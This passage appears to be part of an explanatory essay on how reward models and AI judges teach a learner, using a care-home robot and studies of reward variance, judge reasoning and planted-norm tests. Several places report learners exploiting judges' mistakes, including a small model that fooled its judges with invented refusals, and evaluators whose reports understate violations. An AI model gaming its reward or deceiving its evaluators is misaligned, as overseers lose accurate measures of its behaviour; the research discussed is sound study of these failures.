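The theorem shows that the time the learner takes to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), with the variance measured before training. If the robot starts by waiting on 70% of visits, walking in after a knock on 5% and not knocking on 25%, the variance is about 0.000075 under the precise judge and 0.19 under the crude one. The minimum training time is therefore about 14 times as long with the precise judge. When all the likely answers score nearly the same, each training step is tiny, and Razin and colleagues prove that the steps can't grow quickly.

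They also prove that for any starting model, some perfectly accurate reward model teaches as slowly as you like, while some almost wholly inaccurate one teaches fast. The inaccurate one can teach fast by scoring one very good answer far above all the others, even though it orders the rest wrongly. But it won't help a learner that almost never gives that answer, so the best reward model for one learner may be poor for another. Both proofs assume a simplified learner that has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

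Rescaling the scores can help. GRPO, the training method described earlier, divides the scores by their spread within each group of answers, which enlarges small differences along with any noise in them. Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications also hold for GRPO.

In their main experiment, the researchers used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people, so they knew the "true" score of every answer. They trained five weaker reward models, using the learner's own answers for some prompts and answers from a standard dataset for the others. A sixth used ArmoRM's scores, moved closer together but kept in the same order.

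| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the learner's answers | Accuracy on standard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% learner's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

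Of the five trained models, the one most accurate on standard answers is the worst at judging the learner's own answers.

Razin and colleagues then used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Training on the squeezed scores raised the true score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true scores. After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on standard answers. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because they included a perfect reward model with squeezed scores, and they note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

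Accuracy matters more as training continues. With imperfect reward models, the true score levelled off sooner and could eventually fall because the learner began to exploit the models' mistakes. If a developer only wants to pick the best of several finished answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

### Test scores and trained models

Two judges with nearly the same test scores can have opposite effects on the models they train. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a model built for judging. The two judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three standard tests. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the other's performance on outside tests collapsed, even though rewards rose steadily in both runs.

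The judges differed in the reasons they gave. In one illustration, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its reason is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A learner trained on that judge could score higher by adding bullet points than by showing sympathy. Of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on one test, 59% came with reasons that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

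Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained models' performance, depending on the test. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched reference reasons. These figures come from a handful of judges, several of which the researchers trained themselves. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched, so the measure may partly reflect resemblance to that model. Stated reasons are also not always the real cause of a verdict. Even so, checking them takes little effort and can reveal faults. For example, the reason "compliant, because the robot knocked" shows that a care-home judge has left out the requirement to wait, even on a visit where the robot did wait.

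Liu and colleagues, whose small model learned to fool its judges with invented refusals, also found that their reasoning judges taught well only if they had learned from the gold judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts and reasoned at enough length.

A good test can still predict a lot about how useful a reward model will be. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had more than 100 reward models pick the one correct answer out of four. The scores closely tracked how well a reward model selected among finished answers. They were helpful but not enough for predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which could be much worse if the reward model and the learner were built from different families of language model. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model depends on the learner.

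How well a test predicts training results also depends on its subject. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training runs with 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while scores on CARE, a culture-specific test, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which calls the mismatch between test accuracy and training results the "proxy gap", likewise reports that its own test of individual preferences predicts results better than other tests do. For the care robot's company, a test made from this robot's bedroom visits should be more useful than a well-known general safety test.

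### A direct test with a planted norm

The surest way to find out how an evaluator teaches is to have it teach a norm the researchers already know. The following test is a proposal.

1. Researchers build a simulated home and plant a norm in it, such as "wait for an answer before entering". A program can check every act against this norm.
2. They train one learner on the program's verdicts, which are always correct.
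3. They train an identical learner on the evaluator's verdicts, for as long as the real training would last. The evaluator gets only the evidence it would have in a real home, such as the robot's log.
4. The program scores both learners on new episodes, and the evaluator also reports how often it thinks the second learner breaks the norm.

Suppose a learner trained on correct verdicts breaks the norm in 4% of its acts, and a learner trained on the evaluator's verdicts breaks it in 11%, but the evaluator puts the second learner's rate at 3%. Training with the evaluator then adds 11 − 4 = 7 percentage points of violations, and the evaluator understates the second learner's rate by 11 − 3 = 8 points. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some violations twice. The evaluator didn't cause the remaining 4 points, because the learner breaks the norm that often even when trained on correct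 verdicts.

The two kinds of harm can also occur separately, as these invented results show.

| | Violations after correct verdicts | Violations after the evaluator's verdicts | Evaluator's own report | Harm done | Harm unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 4% | 11% | 3% | 7 points | 8 points |
| Evaluator B | 4% | 11% | 11% | 7 points | 0 points |
| Evaluator C | 4% | 5% | 1% | 1 point | 4 points |

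Evaluator B might be accurate but give scores that barely differ, like the squeezed reward model. The company could use B to monitor the robot but not to train it. Evaluator C teaches well, but its reports are far too favourable.

The unseen harm is a net figure, so it understates the missed violations when some flags are false. In 1,000 acts, the second learner commits 110 violations and Evaluator A flags 30 acts. If all 30 flags are right, the evaluator misses 80 violations. If 10 flags are false accusations, it misses 90. With 1,000 acts from each learner, the 7-point difference has a margin of error of a little over 2 points, but that doesn't include chance variation in training. Researchers would need to train several pairs of learners to see how much the difference varies.

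Earlier experiments already provide most of what is needed to test this question. NormGym has hidden norms that a program can check, so researchers could replace its red marks with an evaluator's verdicts. Razin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained learners on one judge and scored them with another, but the scoring judges were also language models. Liu and colleagues' gold judge accepted the invented refusals, so the training looked successful when scored by that judge. A program that checks the hidden norm directly is much harder to sway with persuasive text, although it can have bugs.

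### What planted norms leave out

A norm that a program can check has clear boundaries, and many real norms don't. "Don't be pushy when you remind people about their medicine" has no obvious test, and residents would disagree about the borderline cases. A planted norm also changes only when the researchers change it, and nobody in a simulation holds a grudge against the robot or wants to please the manager.

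The hardest choice is how the evaluator learns the norm. If the researchers give it the written norm, the test leaves out any mistakes it would have learned from real residents' verdicts. If they train it on labels from simulated residents, they have to invent the residents' errors and may miss the ones that matter. Because a planted norm has only one author, the test also can't show whose norm the evaluator would apply in a real home.

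Familiar norms also make the comparison harder. Language models have already learned that people should wait after knocking, which may hide an evaluator's mistakes about that norm. An arbitrary norm, such as entering only on even-numbered minutes, avoids this problem, but it also keeps the evaluator from using the common sense it would apply to real cases.

Planting several kinds of norms would help, including some with exceptions, such as going straight in after hearing a fall. Even then, a bad result would be more informative than a good one, because an evaluator that can't teach a clear norm in a simulated home is unlikely to teach a vague one in a real home. An evaluator that passes may still fail there.

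### When a validation expires

A validation covers a particular learner, community and judging model, and it can expire when any of them changes.

The learner changes most often, and the judge's error rates can shift within a single training run, as an earlier section showed. A new robot built on a different language model may have habits the judge has never assessed, and Razin and colleagues' results suggest that even a judge whose accuracy is unchanged could teach it badly. The company should therefore check the judge on the new robot's own visits before and during training.

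When the community changes, the old test set becomes misleading, because a judge that still matches the old verdicts will get full marks.

The judging model may change without the company having any say. Ai2, a research institute that tests AI systems on scientific work, reports in *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) that the models that scored two of its tests were deprecated. It replaced them with newer versions from the same families.

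If a company replaces its judge and the accuracy figure stays the same, that is weak reassurance, because the new judge may make different mistakes. If the old and new judges are each right about 95% of 400 stored visits, each makes 20 mistakes. If they share only 5 of these, they disagree about 30 visits. The 15 mistakes that only the new judge makes could all concern residents with quiet voices. The company should run both judges on the same visits while it still has access to the old judge, and read the cases where their verdicts differ.

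### Newer models as judges of research

Newer models may not be better judges, even though they are often better at most things. Some evidence for this comes from a quite different field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance (50%), although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Almost every model's score was close enough to 50% for luck to explain it.

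With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results can't be used to rank the models. But they suggest that a model can lead on general tests and still be a poor judge of these proposals. When two proposals answered the same question, models also seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. A model trained on such verdicts might learn to write proposals that fit the question but aren't worth carrying out.

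The researchers' own verdicts needed a lot of preparation before they could serve as a reference standard. At first, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. It rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements one-on-one and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five brought it to 77%. The test therefore leaves out most of the close calls. A home that tested its judge only on acts that every resident sees the same way would likewise leave the judge's verdicts on the bedside tables unchecked. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted on LessWrong, an online forum, also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

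### The regress objection

The doubts about TASTE's labels lead to a more general objection. The company validates the judge by comparing it with reviewers, but the reviewers are evaluators too, so somebody has to validate them, and then whoever validated them. The chain goes on forever, runs in a circle, or stops at a standard that nobody has checked. Philosophers call a general form of this puzzle the problem of the criterion. A planted norm avoids the problem only because the researchers made the norm up.

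The objection rules out certainty, but some standards are still better than others. A reviewer with corridor video can correct a judge that has only the log, even if nobody has certified the reviewer. There are three main proposals for where the company can reasonably stop.

**Independent sources that agree.** If two standards are each wrong about 10% of acts, and their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 1%. They agree on 82% of acts, and just 1.2% of these shared verdicts are wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can spot unsound research proposals, uses this approach by comparing the same model verdicts with labels derived from a machine-learning conference, with the judgments of experts who saw only the proposals, and with the cases where these two standards agree. Under ordinary instructions, LLaMA-3.3-70B passed every proposal the experts judged sound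 but caught only 5.4% of those they judged unsound. A model that passes nearly everything will score poorly by any standard that labels many proposals unsound, so its poor result doesn't depend much on which standard was right about each proposal.

As with panels of judges, agreement is much weaker evidence if the sources share errors. If both standards are wrong about the same 5% of acts, the error rate when they agree rises from 1.2% to 5.6%. This approach also sets aside the acts on which the sources disagree, which are often the ones the company most needs to settle.

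**The community's later reactions.** The company could have the judge predict which of the robot's acts residents will object to next month, then compare the predictions with the actual objections. Nobody can adjust the judge to fit reactions that haven't happened yet. *IdeaTaste* (2026) applies this kind of test to research ideas. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature frozen at 2025, which were compared with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches that people went on to pursue. In blind expert review, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This gives some independent support for using later human work as the standard, because the ideas missing from it could have been good ones that everybody had overlooked.

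But later reactions are also judgements, and they can favour one kind of act over another. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, and notes that this favours practical improvements that many others can reuse. In a home, the reactions may also depend on the judge being tested. If the judge spends a year allowing the robot to knock and walk in, residents may stop complaining, and the judge's prediction that nobody would object will come true.

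An accountable body, such as a residents' committee, could decide disputed cases, publish its reasons and hear appeals. This stops the regress by authority rather than by proof that the committee is right. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1953 that the court was infallible only because it was final. The committee's decisions can be final for this month's robot training and still be open to correction next month.

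Appeals expose false accusations more readily than missed violations, because people seldom appeal when they have wrongly been let off. The robot has no interest in appealing, so residents need the right to challenge a verdict of "compliant" as well as a verdict of "violation". The share of appeals that succeed isn't the error rate for all verdicts, because the appealed verdicts aren't a random sample. The staff, or the most talkative members, can also come to control an appeals committee.

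These proposals suit different disputes. A door sensor and Mrs Hall's own account can settle whether she answered before the robot came in, and a vote on that would make little sense. Residents' later reactions can show whether they generally mind a four-second wait, as long as they feel free to complain. But if half of them mind and half don't, more evidence won't produce a single correct verdict, and the home needs someone with the authority to choose a rule and a duty to reconsider it.
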